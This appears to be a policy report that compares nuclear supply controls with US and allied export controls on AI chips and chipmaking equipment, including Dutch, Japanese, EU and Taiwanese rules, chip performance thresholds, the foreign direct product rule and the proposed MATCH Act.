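Even in nuclear trade, goods from large supplier countries reach programmes that those countries officially want to restrict. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), by C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks, identified seven Indian companies with contracts to buy goods for an enrichment plant outside IAEA safeguards. Between January 2017 and July 2019, these companies bought mainly from vendors in Japan, China, Germany, South Korea and the United States, all NSG members. The purchases may not all have gone to the plant or broken a rule, since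 contractors have other customers and many goods are uncontrolled, but they show that a buyer can try vendors in many countries. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade Networks* also reports that the number of countries that make and supply sensitive dual-use goods has recently grown.

### How long the goods stay useful

A small amount of nuclear material is enough for a weapon, and it lasts practically for ever. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. Once a country has secretly acquired that much, refusing to supply more makes little difference. Much of the equipment lasts for decades too. *Understanding the Impact of the Secondary Market on Proliferation* (Sayre and Gray, 2019) notes that buyers are becoming more willing to consider used or remanufactured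 goods. An old machine tool can still cut accurate parts, so a government has to worry about second-hand sales as well as exports from the factory.

AI chips work for years but fall behind quickly. The amount of computing used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, according to an estimate in *Artificial Intelligence*. If that continued, a stock of chips just large enough for today's biggest training run could do only a sixteenth of the biggest run two years later. A leak of chips therefore does less lasting damage than a leak of plutonium, provided the controls keep working on newer chips.

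Belfield says that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months. "Months" is an exaggeration, since in early 2026 the US government was still restricting the H200, which NVIDIA had by then followed with two newer generations. As methods improve, models can also need less computing, which lets old chips run them, and a model trained on stockpiled chips remains useful after the chips are obsolete. Stockpiling is a poor way to stay at the frontier, but it can work quite well for a user that only needs a certain level of capability.

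Chipmaking machines such as lithography scanners age much more slowly than the chips they make, so in this respect they are more like nuclear reactors than GPUs.

### Who needs repairs and new supplies

A supplier has more influence after the sale if the buyer needs further supplies. Most power reactors need new fuel every year or two, along with occasional parts. That influence is weaker if the buyer can find another supplier, as India did for its plant at Tarapur. The United States built the plant and supplied its enriched fuel, but stopped deliveries after a 1978 American law required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. France took over the supply, followed by China and Russia, so the plant kept running even though India did not accept the condition.

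The nuclear industry wants servicing to be easier to license. The World Nuclear Association's *Good Practice in Nuclear Exports* argues that parts and repairs for a plant under international safeguards pose little proliferation risk. The association represents the companies that sell these parts and services, but the argument is reasonable because inspectors would still monitor the plant. But servicing a Chinese chip factory directly supports the production that the controls are meant to prevent, and no inspector checks what the factory makes.

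ASML and the American toolmakers also know more about their machines than any outside repair company. Nobody else has ASML's experience with an EUV light source, whereas France could fuel an American reactor, so withdrawing service would probably hurt a chip factory more than withdrawing fuel hurt Tarapur. However, simpler machines are easier to maintain without the manufacturer, and a factory with a good stock of parts could keep running for some time.

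Finished AI chips need much less support. An operator has to replace failed chips and may want software updates, but NVIDIA's engineers don't have to visit the data centre to keep it working. Suppliers who control servicing can therefore influence who makes chips, but they have very little influence over who keeps using them.

### The size of the civilian market

A little over 400 power reactors operate worldwide, and nuclear sales are few enough that governments can examine many exports one by one. Licensing is slow, and the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, complains that most export authorities don't issue general licences for nuclear goods, although they do for some other dual-use goods.

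The chip trade is far larger than the nuclear trade, and most of it has nothing to do with advanced AI. Belfield uses an earlier estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. If so, governments could control AI chips tightly and leave nearly everyone else alone. Epoch AI later estimated that AI chips account for about 12 per cent of advanced wafers. This figure is higher partly because it counts wafers rather than chips, and one AI processor uses several times as much silicon as a phone chip. AI production has also grown quickly. Even allowing for the different measures, the sector under control is clearly no longer a tiny part of advanced chipmaking.

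Nearly all AI chips also do legal commercial work, and the same chip can be used to recommend videos or help develop a weapon. Refusing an export therefore usually stops a great deal of harmless use along with whatever the government fears. It also costs the seller more than most nuclear refusals do, so companies have a stronger reason to lobby against the rules. A country with enough domestic demand for AI chips can also offer its own chipmakers a viable market. Few countries that wanted centrifuges for a secret weapons programme could offer one to their own centrifuge makers.

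### Inspectors for uranium, none for chips

An export licence records where goods are supposed to go. In nuclear trade, IAEA inspectors can then visit the buyer, count fuel assemblies, take samples and check seals and cameras. They can compare the amount of material with the country's declarations over many years. The agency can report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. No treaty gives anyone similar rights over AI chips, so exporting governments depend on paperwork, intelligence and whatever visits the buyer's government allows.

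Safeguards give nuclear suppliers a second chance to detect a mistake, though inspectors haven't stopped every violation. Iraq deceived them before 1991. NTI's *New article and story map detail state-sponsored nuclear dual-use trafficking* describes how pressure transducers, gauges that an enrichment plant needs, got from Massachusetts to Iran's plant at Natanz despite strict American controls.

Counting AI chips would be relatively easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start at once if governments let them into data centres, where they would count chips and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Servers around the world might also check a chip's location by sending it signals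 and timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The chip would need strong protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted its secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A uranium sample shows how far it has been enriched, but a GPU looks the same whatever it has been computing. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably struggle to identify hidden training runs from outside signs such as electricity use. Re-running part of the declared work would give better evidence, but both sides would have to trust the data centre that re-ran it. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart examine still need years of research.

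Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluding from the nuclear record that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that arms control has handled before. They would need to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and to set up an incomplete inspection system early so they could expand it once they had the political will. The nuclear precedent suggests this would take time. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members did not agree on the standard model for NPT inspections until the early 1970s.

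### The end of the American enrichment monopoly

Concentrated supply makes a refusal to sell effective while the concentration lasts, but it can also push buyers to find or build alternatives, as happened with uranium enrichment. Around 1970 the US government supplied nearly all the enrichment that Western power companies bought. Its huge plants dated from the weapons programme, and building a rival was extremely expensive, so its position looked about as secure as TSMC's does now.

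US dominance of uranium enrichment ended within about a decade. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to the creation of Urenco. France and several partners formed Eurodif in 1973 to build a large plant, and the Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western Europe. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new orders because it had already committed all its future capacity, which convinced many foreign customers that they needed another supplier. Eurodif's plant started production in 1979. By then Congress had attached stricter conditions to American nuclear exports, but many buyers could turn to other suppliers. Urenco now owns the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

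Competition between suppliers soon made sensitive nuclear technology easier to obtain. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, over American objections. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that cooperation between Washington and Moscow did much to limit this competition, and that the conditions for this may be eroding.

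The new enrichment suppliers had advantages that a new chip supplier may not have. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had already enriched uranium for their own weapons, and Washington could not treat its European allies as enemies. But the American monopoly ended because friendly customers could not rely on American supply and paid for alternatives, and chip customers could do the same. Memory makers and TSMC are short of capacity, so allied governments and large buyers have good reason to pay for new suppliers, even if they fully support the controls on China. If those suppliers opened in countries with weaker rules, governments would have to persuade more suppliers to refuse sales to China.

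### How A. Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs

The second precedent began in one of those new enrichment projects, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied the Netherlands' part of the project. In 1974, at the plant in Almelo, he helped translate documents on a German centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about the companies that made the parts.

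The list of companies was nearly as useful as the designs because Pakistan could not make every component. It bought many of them in Europe and elsewhere, often before governments had thought to control them, and was producing highly enriched uranium by the first half of the 1980s. One employee with access to documents had given Pakistan knowledge that three governments were trying to protect, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

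Stolen designs would help a would-be maker of EUV scanners much less than they helped Pakistan. A centrifuge of the type Khan first copied has about a hundred parts, while an EUV light source alone has hundreds of thousands. A list of the scanner's suppliers would also be of little use if they all refused to sell. Pakistan only had to enrich enough uranium for weapons, even if the work was expensive and many centrifuges broke. A scanner, by contrast, has to print billions of tiny features accurately on wafer after wafer.

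However, a government that cared more about independence than profit might not need a scanner as good as ASML's, because it could accept slow machines and many faulty chips. People who have worked on the technology can also take with them practical knowledge that drawings don't contain. Khan's case therefore shows less about how quickly a country could copy a scanner than about how weak export controls are when documents and staff are poorly protected.

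### Why advocates expect the concentration to last

Advocates of control through chips accept that concentration could end, but they expect that to take a long time. Belfield writes that companies and governments spent decades and trillions of dollars building this supply chain. Several firms have near-monopolies with high profit margins, and he takes competitors' failure to win that business as evidence of high barriers to entry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that supply is hard to increase quickly, but also warns that the concentration could change.

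This argument is convincing for ordinary commercial competitors, but less so for a government willing to cover losses year after year. High profit margins also attract new entrants. Competitors to the American enrichment plants faced high barriers to entry too, and the countries that overcame those barriers used public money.

The number of hard steps is a better argument. An enrichment programme mainly had to solve one very difficult problem, while a country that wants its own leading-edge chips has to replace scanners, optics, resist, inspection machines, memory and more. If five such efforts each had an independent, even chance of success within ten years, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 3 per cent. The true chance would be higher because the efforts are not independent: the same money, engineers and political determination support all of them. The country would also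 gain from partial success, since each part it replaced would leave foreign governments with one less thing to refuse.

The advocates can also reply that chip technology quickly becomes obsolete. Pakistan could use a stolen centrifuge design for decades, but if a country copied today's scanner or GPU, the leaders would have moved on by the time the copy worked. This helps governments that want to keep a lead in AI. It helps less if they want to prevent a particular dangerous use, because the computing power needed for that use doesn't grow just because the newest chips are faster. The requirement is a fixed threshold, like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, and a country several years behind will eventually reach it.

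Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. These claims about China's progress can't be confirmed or refuted from the number of suppliers or the history of nuclear supply.

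## What do the supplying governments control, and where do their rules differ?

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all control some chipmaking equipment that the Wassenaar Arrangement's list leaves out. The American rules also cover named companies, ordinary goods going to an advanced factory, and the work of American engineers. The other governments' rules depend mostly on whether a machine is on a list. As a result, a Chinese factory that can't get a machine or a repair from an American company can sometimes get it legally from a Dutch or Japanese one.

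### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSIS distinguishes the 11 types of equipment that only advanced factories use from "node-agnostic" machines, which can also make older chips. American companies need a licence to sell any of the 11 types to anyone in China, but need one for a node-agnostic machine only if it is going to a factory that makes advanced chips.

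In 2022 SMIC, China's largest foundry, had some plants that made 14-nanometre chips and others that made 28-nanometre chips. An American company could still sell an ordinary etching machine to a 28-nanometre plant, but BIS would by default refuse the same sale to a 14-nanometre plant. Neither kind of plant could expect to get any of the 11 advanced types. The rules thus let SMIC expand its older production and were meant to stop its newer production, but they depended on officials being able to tell the plants apart. The rules also applied these limits to components and expert advice.

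BIS treated foreign-owned factories in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. If the owner was headquartered in one of the trusted country groups, BIS would decide license applications case by case. Soon after October 2022, it gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permissions to keep buying equipment for their plants in China.

The official reason for the controls was military. American officials argue that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" lets its armed forces use technology that commercial companies buy, according to *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky, 2026). They also wanted to keep as large a lead as possible in AI and advanced chips. The controls have also become a bargaining tool. In May 2025 BIS began requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed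 to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

### The January 2023 understanding

The United States consulted its allies before imposing its October 2022 export controls but acted without them. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it would accept costs itself before asking others to. Acting alone was a gamble, because it left the Chinese market open to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

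In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since the three governments had not settled every detail. They published no text, probably because they hoped secrecy would make China less inclined to retaliate. Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and would not let their companies "backfill", which means selling China the types of equipment that American companies no longer could.

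The main technical question was which lithography machines counted as advanced. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019, and there was little reason to restrict the least advanced machines, a type that factories already used widely in the mid-1980s. That left three kinds of deep ultraviolet machine, of which immersion is the most advanced. CSIS inferred that the governments had probably drawn the line at immersion. A Chinese company, SMEE, was already marketing the two older kinds, although its best machines were still prototypes. The Dutch rules later showed that CSIS was largely right.

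Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September, which gave Chinese factories several months to stock up.

### The Netherlands

American persuasion and Dutch security concerns both influenced the Dutch rules. The first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence before they stopped the EUV sales, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the CSIS comparison of export control laws (Allen and Goldston, 2025). In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner, had made "an emphatic appeal"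 over EUV.

The government has since added equipment in stages:

- **From September 2023**, exporters needed a licence for newer immersion scanners, from ASML's NXT:2000i model onwards, and for some deposition equipment.
- **From September 2024**, they also needed one for two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.
- **From April 2025**, the requirement covered more measuring and testing equipment, and software that factories use to improve production.

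Reinette Klever, the trade minister at the time of the second step, said she had acted "for reasons of security", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The change also meant that ASML would apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licences for the two older models.

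Dutch officials judge each export application separately by product, use, buyer and destination, under rules that don't name China. For the newest immersion machines, this can amount to a ban. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that in January 2024 ASML told investors it did not expect any licences that year to ship the NXT:2000 and later models to China, and that the restrictions would reduce its equipment sales there by 10 to 15 per cent. For other machines, officials can approve a sale to one factory and refuse a sale to another.

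ASML could still lose a lot of revenue if export controls tighten. China provided 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government also worries that stricter controls would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would push the Netherlands to tighten its controls further. In November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" over the bill, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

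Dutch officials also fear retaliation. China's ambassador warned the Netherlands that cooperating with the American controls would "not be without consequences". Rogowsky writes that Dutch officials grew anxious about being the only EU country openly acting against China, so they pressed for a common European approach. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, warns the Dutch government to consider its vulnerability before accepting more American controls. These concerns help explain the neutral wording of the Dutch rules and the government's interest in moving controls onto an EU list.

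### Japan

Japan's July 2023 rules cover 23 types of equipment: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list is broader than the first Dutch one because Japanese companies make a wider range of machines. Japan also says that it isn't targeting China, and its rules don't name the country. But exporters can use simpler licences for 42 friendly destinations, and China isn't one of them.

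In September 2024 Japan added certain scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design that the newest processors use, to its export controls. In January 2025 it announced plans to control 21 more items, including further chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry responded that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

Japan's export controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The modern system took shape after a scandal in 1987, when American intelligence found that Toshiba Machine had supplied the Soviet Union with machines for milling submarine propellers. The sales broke the rules of the Western committee that preceded Wassenaar. Japan then tightened its law and based its controls largely on internationally agreed lists. The act also lets the government control an item without international agreement if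 exporting it would obstruct "international peace and security", and Japan cited this power in 2023.

Japan limits the scope of its controls mainly for commercial reasons. China bought around half of the chipmaking equipment Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. Allen and Goldston cite a Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, so a Japanese company might get a licence where an American competitor would expect a refusal. Members of the US Congress have pressed Japan to do more. In February 2025 the two countries' leaders agreed to keep discussing how to align their controls, but their statement included no specific measures.

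### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's control list follows the multilateral groups. Until August 2024, the law allowed it to control only items those groups had agreed on by consensus. An amendment then added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as a basis for controls. This could cover an arrangement among a few countries, such as the January 2023 understanding. By March 2025, South Korea had not used this power to match the Dutch and Japanese controls. Its list of prohibited buyers is based on UN Security Council sanctions and doesn't cover China's chipmakers as such.

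China's importance to South Korean companies largely explains this. In 2022, about 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, although that includes chips for foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large Chinese factories. The government has feared that China would retaliate against an economy that depends heavily on exports.

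South Korea protects chip technology through a separate law, which requires companies to get the trade ministry's approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". An industry report says the government has often used this law to stop transfers to China. Because the law is meant to protect Korean industry from competitors, it may block a transfer that helps a Chinese memory maker catch up but leave South Korean toolmakers free to sell equipment to that same company.

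Taiwan isn't a member of the multilateral groups, largely because most governments don't recognise it as a state, but it bases its control list on the EU's. It goes further than South Korea in two respects. Its rules name China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, which makes it a partial exception among America's partners. It also added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted companies in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to export to them. When Allen and Goldston published their comparison three months earlier, no ally had publicly put a Chinese AI or chip company on such a list.

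Taiwan regards its chip industry as part of its defence, since other countries have more reason to protect an island whose chips they need. It therefore restricts people and investment as well as goods. Companies need approval to invest in Chinese chip plants, and a 2022 law requires a review before employees who work on certain core technologies travel to China. A travel rule can't stop remote work, though. A Taiwanese research institute found that the Chinese company Bitmain had used engineers working remotely from Taiwan to help design controlled AI chips.

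### How the EU got past the Wassenaar deadlock

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, Annex I, but national authorities decide on licences. Until 2021 European export controls relied entirely on what the multilateral groups had agreed, according to WTTL's *EU compiling national export controls lists*. Under the regulation adopted that year, the European Commission can still add items to Annex I only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under those groups or under a treaty.

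Russia's membership in Wassenaar therefore also caused a problem for the EU. In January 2024 the Commission said Russia had reportedly blocked Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies. Without a Wassenaar decision, the EU had no commitment to reflect in its own list, so Russia could in effect keep an item off a list meant partly to restrict exports to Russia.

Countries could get around this by acting alone. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used it for its equipment rules. Article 10 lets other member states require licences for items on that country's list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that the July 2026 compilation has entries from only three countries. The Dutch list covers lithography, deposition, etching and metrology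 equipment, Spain's includes chipmaking and inspection equipment, and Finland's covers processors such as GPUs and TPUs. National lists leave gaps between countries and make the Netherlands the obvious target for Chinese retaliation.

The Commission changed Annex I based on the member states' own commitments, without agreement from Wassenaar as a whole. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, could have objected to the change but did not.

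The new entries took effect on 15 November 2025 and are numbered in the 500s to distinguish them from entries that the multilateral groups agreed. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*, they cover very powerful chips, EUV lithography equipment and its masks, and certain machines for etching, deposition and electron microscopy. The Netherlands amended its national rules from the same day, but its national list still included lithography in July 2026, presumably because the EU entry covers EUV machines and not immersion DUV. The Netherlands therefore still bears most of the responsibility for the Dutch controls that matter most to China.

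The member states used the same method again in April 2026, and the resulting entries took effect on 20 November. The National Law Review (2026) lists the new equipment:

- machines for atomic layer deposition of two metals, molybdenum and ruthenium
- machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist or develop it
- machines that inspect EUV masks and the blanks from which companies make them
- machines that trim EUV-printed patterns with particle or light beams
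- machines that deposit the mirror coating on EUV masks
- two types of machine that clean wafers one at a time.

Japanese companies dominate several of these markets, including EUV resist coating and mask inspection, so those entries will probably stop few current European sales. But they make it harder for a European company to develop a replacement and sell it to China. The entry on molybdenum and ruthenium could have a more immediate effect, because it could restrict sales by the Dutch company ASM International.

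This route is much faster than Wassenaar's, which can take up to three years. The first set of entries took effect just under six months after the member states announced their commitments, and the second set took about seven months. These figures slightly overstate the EU's speed because they leave out the time governments spent negotiating the commitments. The route avoids Russia's veto, but any member state could still block new entries because the EU relied on all 27 governments to agree.

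Countries outside the EU may also follow its list. Britain planned a similar update for December 2025, and Norway is expected to copy the 2026 entries, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). Exporters can still send many listed goods to nine partner countries, including the United States and Japan, under a standing EU authorisation. They need a licence to export listed goods to China, but a national government could in principle approve every application.

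### Which chips the new EU entry catches

The November 2026 update also widened the EU's controls on chips. The 2025 entry covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Under the American definition, TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can do 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 2,400, as does one that can do 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

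The new entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, if they are designed for data centres and have a performance density of at least 5.92:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimetres of applicable die area has a density of 2,400 ÷ 400 = 6.0, so it needs a licence. If the designer enlarged the die to 410 square millimetres without making the chip faster, the density would fall to about 5.85 and the entry would no longer cover it.

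The density test exists because buyers can combine small chips. Three chips with a TPP of 2,400 have more total computing power than one chip at the 6,000 limit. Without the test, a company could divide a powerful processor into several smaller ones and sell them freely. Enlarging a die to lower its density is less attractive, since the extra silicon costs more and does no useful work. "Applicable" area excludes dies with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old process.

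A manufacturer can still design a useful chip within these limits. NVIDIA's H20, made for China, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a die of about 814 square millimetres by commonly published figures. Its density is therefore 2.9, about half the limit. The chip still runs AI models well because it has fast memory, which neither TPP nor density measures.

The EU limits, a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92, match ones in the American rules of October 2023, but those rules also cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 and 900 square millimetres of applicable area has a density of about 5.6, so it would need a licence under the American rule but not under the EU's. This difference matters less because no European company makes a leading AI chip. The EU entry probably matters most for chips that someone has imported into Europe and wants to resell.

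### Named factories, servicing and components

The table compares the main legal powers. It follows Allen and Goldston, whose account of South Korea and Japan goes up to March 2025, and adds the later Taiwanese listings and EU changes. "Gap" marks the differences that matter most for Chinese chipmaking.

| What the government can control | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
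|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment beyond the Wassenaar list | Yes | Yes, through national and EU lists | Yes | Legal basis since 2024, but no matching controls by March 2025 | Yes, 12 categories for China |
| Sales to named companies or factories | Yes | **Gap:** only through EU sanctions | **Gap:** only buyers linked to weapons or certain military uses | **Gap:** only buyers under UN sanctions | Partly; the list includes Huawei and SMIC |
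| Unlisted goods for advanced chip factories | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Servicing and advice | Yes, for advanced chip production in China | **Gap:** only weapons and some military uses | **Gap:** only weapons of mass destruction | **Gap:** only weapons of mass destruction | **Gap:** no export control, though other laws restrict some work |
| Unlisted components for Chinese toolmakers | Yes | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap**, except for companies on its list |
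| Goods made abroad | Yes, under the foreign direct product rule | No | No | No | No |

Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export administration, identified three of these gaps in testimony to the Senate in February 2023. He said the understanding with Japan and the Netherlands would not include controls on named buyers, on the work of Dutch and Japanese citizens, or on goods for making chip equipment in China. The Netherlands and Japan have since expanded their rules, but mostly by adding items to lists, which doesn't close any of the three gaps.

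The first gap means that a Dutch or Japanese company can often sell an unlisted machine to a factory that American companies can't supply. Dutch officials can consider the buyer when they review a licence application for a listed scanner, but they have no application to review for an unlisted tool. The EU's catch-all rules cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and a commercial chip factory normally falls outside them. Some member states extend these rules to cases where the exporter only suspects such a use. The Netherlands, Germany and France don't, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

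The EU could put a Chinese factory under sanctions instead, but that requires every member government to agree. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they too would need sanctions to restrict exports to a particular country. European export law is designed for controls that apply to goods whatever their destination, so a list of Chinese factories would be a bigger legal change for the EU than for the United States.

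Servicing is probably the most important gap in the short term, because it affects machines that Chinese factories already have. ASML has more than 300 systems in China, according to IO+. EU law generally exempts from export controls the minimum technical information that an owner needs to install, operate or repair a machine, if the machine isn't controlled or its export was approved. The Dutch government allegedly declined to renew one of ASML's licences for parts and servicing, but some of this work must have continued, because ASML was still warning in 2026 about what a full ban would cost. Its finance chief estimated the cost at 14 to 15 per cent of revenue, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year on the 2025 figures. That gives the Dutch government a strong reason to leave this gap open.

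Over the longer term, components matter more than complete machines. A Chinese factory that buys a foreign machine can make more chips, but a Chinese toolmaker that buys good lenses, lasers or valves can learn to make machines that no foreign government controls. Partly for this reason, BIS put SMEE on its Entity List in December 2022, which made it harder for the company to get light sources and mirrors. Germany has been more cautious about restricting components. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked it to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, and that it was reluctant. In July 2024 Germany added some equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list, but these were again complete machines, not components.

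The lack of rules on goods made abroad also makes controls easier to avoid. After Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, some Japanese companies moved production of those chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Moving production of a scanner would be much harder, but a company could more easily move production of simpler tools and parts.

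Allen and Goldston argue that weak legal powers can't fully explain why the allies control less than the United States. Japan and the Netherlands found a basis in existing law once they decided to act. The servicing gap supports this argument. Most of these governments can already control services that help another country make weapons of mass destruction, and the United States used the same kind of power in 2022 by declaring that support for advanced chip production in China "could involve" such weapons. The Netherlands or Japan might be able to adopt that interpretation without a new law, although their courts might not accept it. Either government would have to explain why repairing a machine in a commercial factory counts as helping a weapons programme. Its companies would also lose the work, and China might retaliate.

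## How does Washington reach machines made abroad, and do its partners accept it?

The United States claims authority over many chipmaking machines built in other countries because they contain American parts, or chips made with American equipment. So far it has exempted most machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. A bill called the MATCH Act would give those governments a deadline to match the American controls and apply American law to their exports if they didn't. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, despite strong Dutch objections.

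### How a foreign machine comes under American law

Under the de minimis rule, American law covers a foreign product bound for most destinations, including China, if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. Controlled content means parts, software or technology that would themselves need a licence for that destination. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $10 million and contains $3 million of American parts, of which $2 million worth would need a licence for China. The controlled share is 20 per cent, so the rule does not cover the machine. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, the limit is 10 per cent, which the same machine would exceed.

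BIS can also set the limit at zero, so that a single controlled American part is enough to bring a machine under US rules. In October 2023 it did this for shipments of two older ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. It exempted countries that controlled exports of the same machines themselves. The Netherlands has qualified since 2024, when it added both models to its own control list, as Washington had wanted.

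The foreign direct product rule can apply even to an item with no American parts. An exporter has to work through three questions:

1. Did the manufacturer make the item directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology?
2. Is the item going to a country, company or use that the rule names?
3. Does an exemption apply, for instance because the exporting country has similar controls?

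If the answers are yes, yes and no, the exporter needs an American licence, even if the item never enters the United States. Almost every advanced chip meets the first condition, because nearly all chip factories use American equipment. BIS used this dependence in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, but TSMC stopped supplying it that September because it could not have kept its factories running without American machines.

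In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made in this way. Modern machines have many chips in their controllers, so nearly all such machines now meet the first condition, and who needs a licence depends largely on the exemptions.

### Three machines for the same Chinese factory

Suppose a Dutch, a South Korean and an Israeli company each want to sell an ordinary inspection machine to the same Chinese factory. The factory's owner is one of the Entity List companies to which the December 2024 rule applies most strictly. Each machine contains a controller chip made with American equipment, and each company ships from its home country without help from American citizens.

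| Shipped from | American licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No | It is one of the 33 countries that BIS exempted |
| South Korea | No | It is in Country Group A:5, for which this part of the rule covers only one category of equipment, and ordinary inspection machines fall outside it |
| Israel | Yes | It is neither one of the 33 countries nor in Country Group A:5 |

The three machines might be technically identical, but an American company would also need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The Dutch and South Korean companies could normally make the sale. The rule is therefore most lenient towards the countries whose machines matter most to China. BIS presumably accepted this because it needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation on scanners and other advanced equipment.

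### What the MATCH Act would require

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Republican Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim introduced a Senate bill on 8 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

The bill would require American officials to list the most important equipment and the Chinese factories that should not receive it, then ask the supplier countries to adopt matching controls. At the deadline, the officials would have to certify that all of those countries had done so or name the ones that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to exports from the countries named.

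The table compares the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the replacement text Baumgartner offered less than three weeks later, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | House bill as introduced | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for partners to align | 150 days | 240 days |
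| Extension | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing of machines in listed factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Equipment covered automatically | All immersion DUV scanners, and certain etching and deposition tools | Equipment already under a presumption of denial, and specified entries on the American control list |
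| Chinese factories covered | Advanced factories; any that Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned or controlled; and many of their partners' | Advanced factories; those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American rules already restrict; and those of every Chinese toolmaker |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

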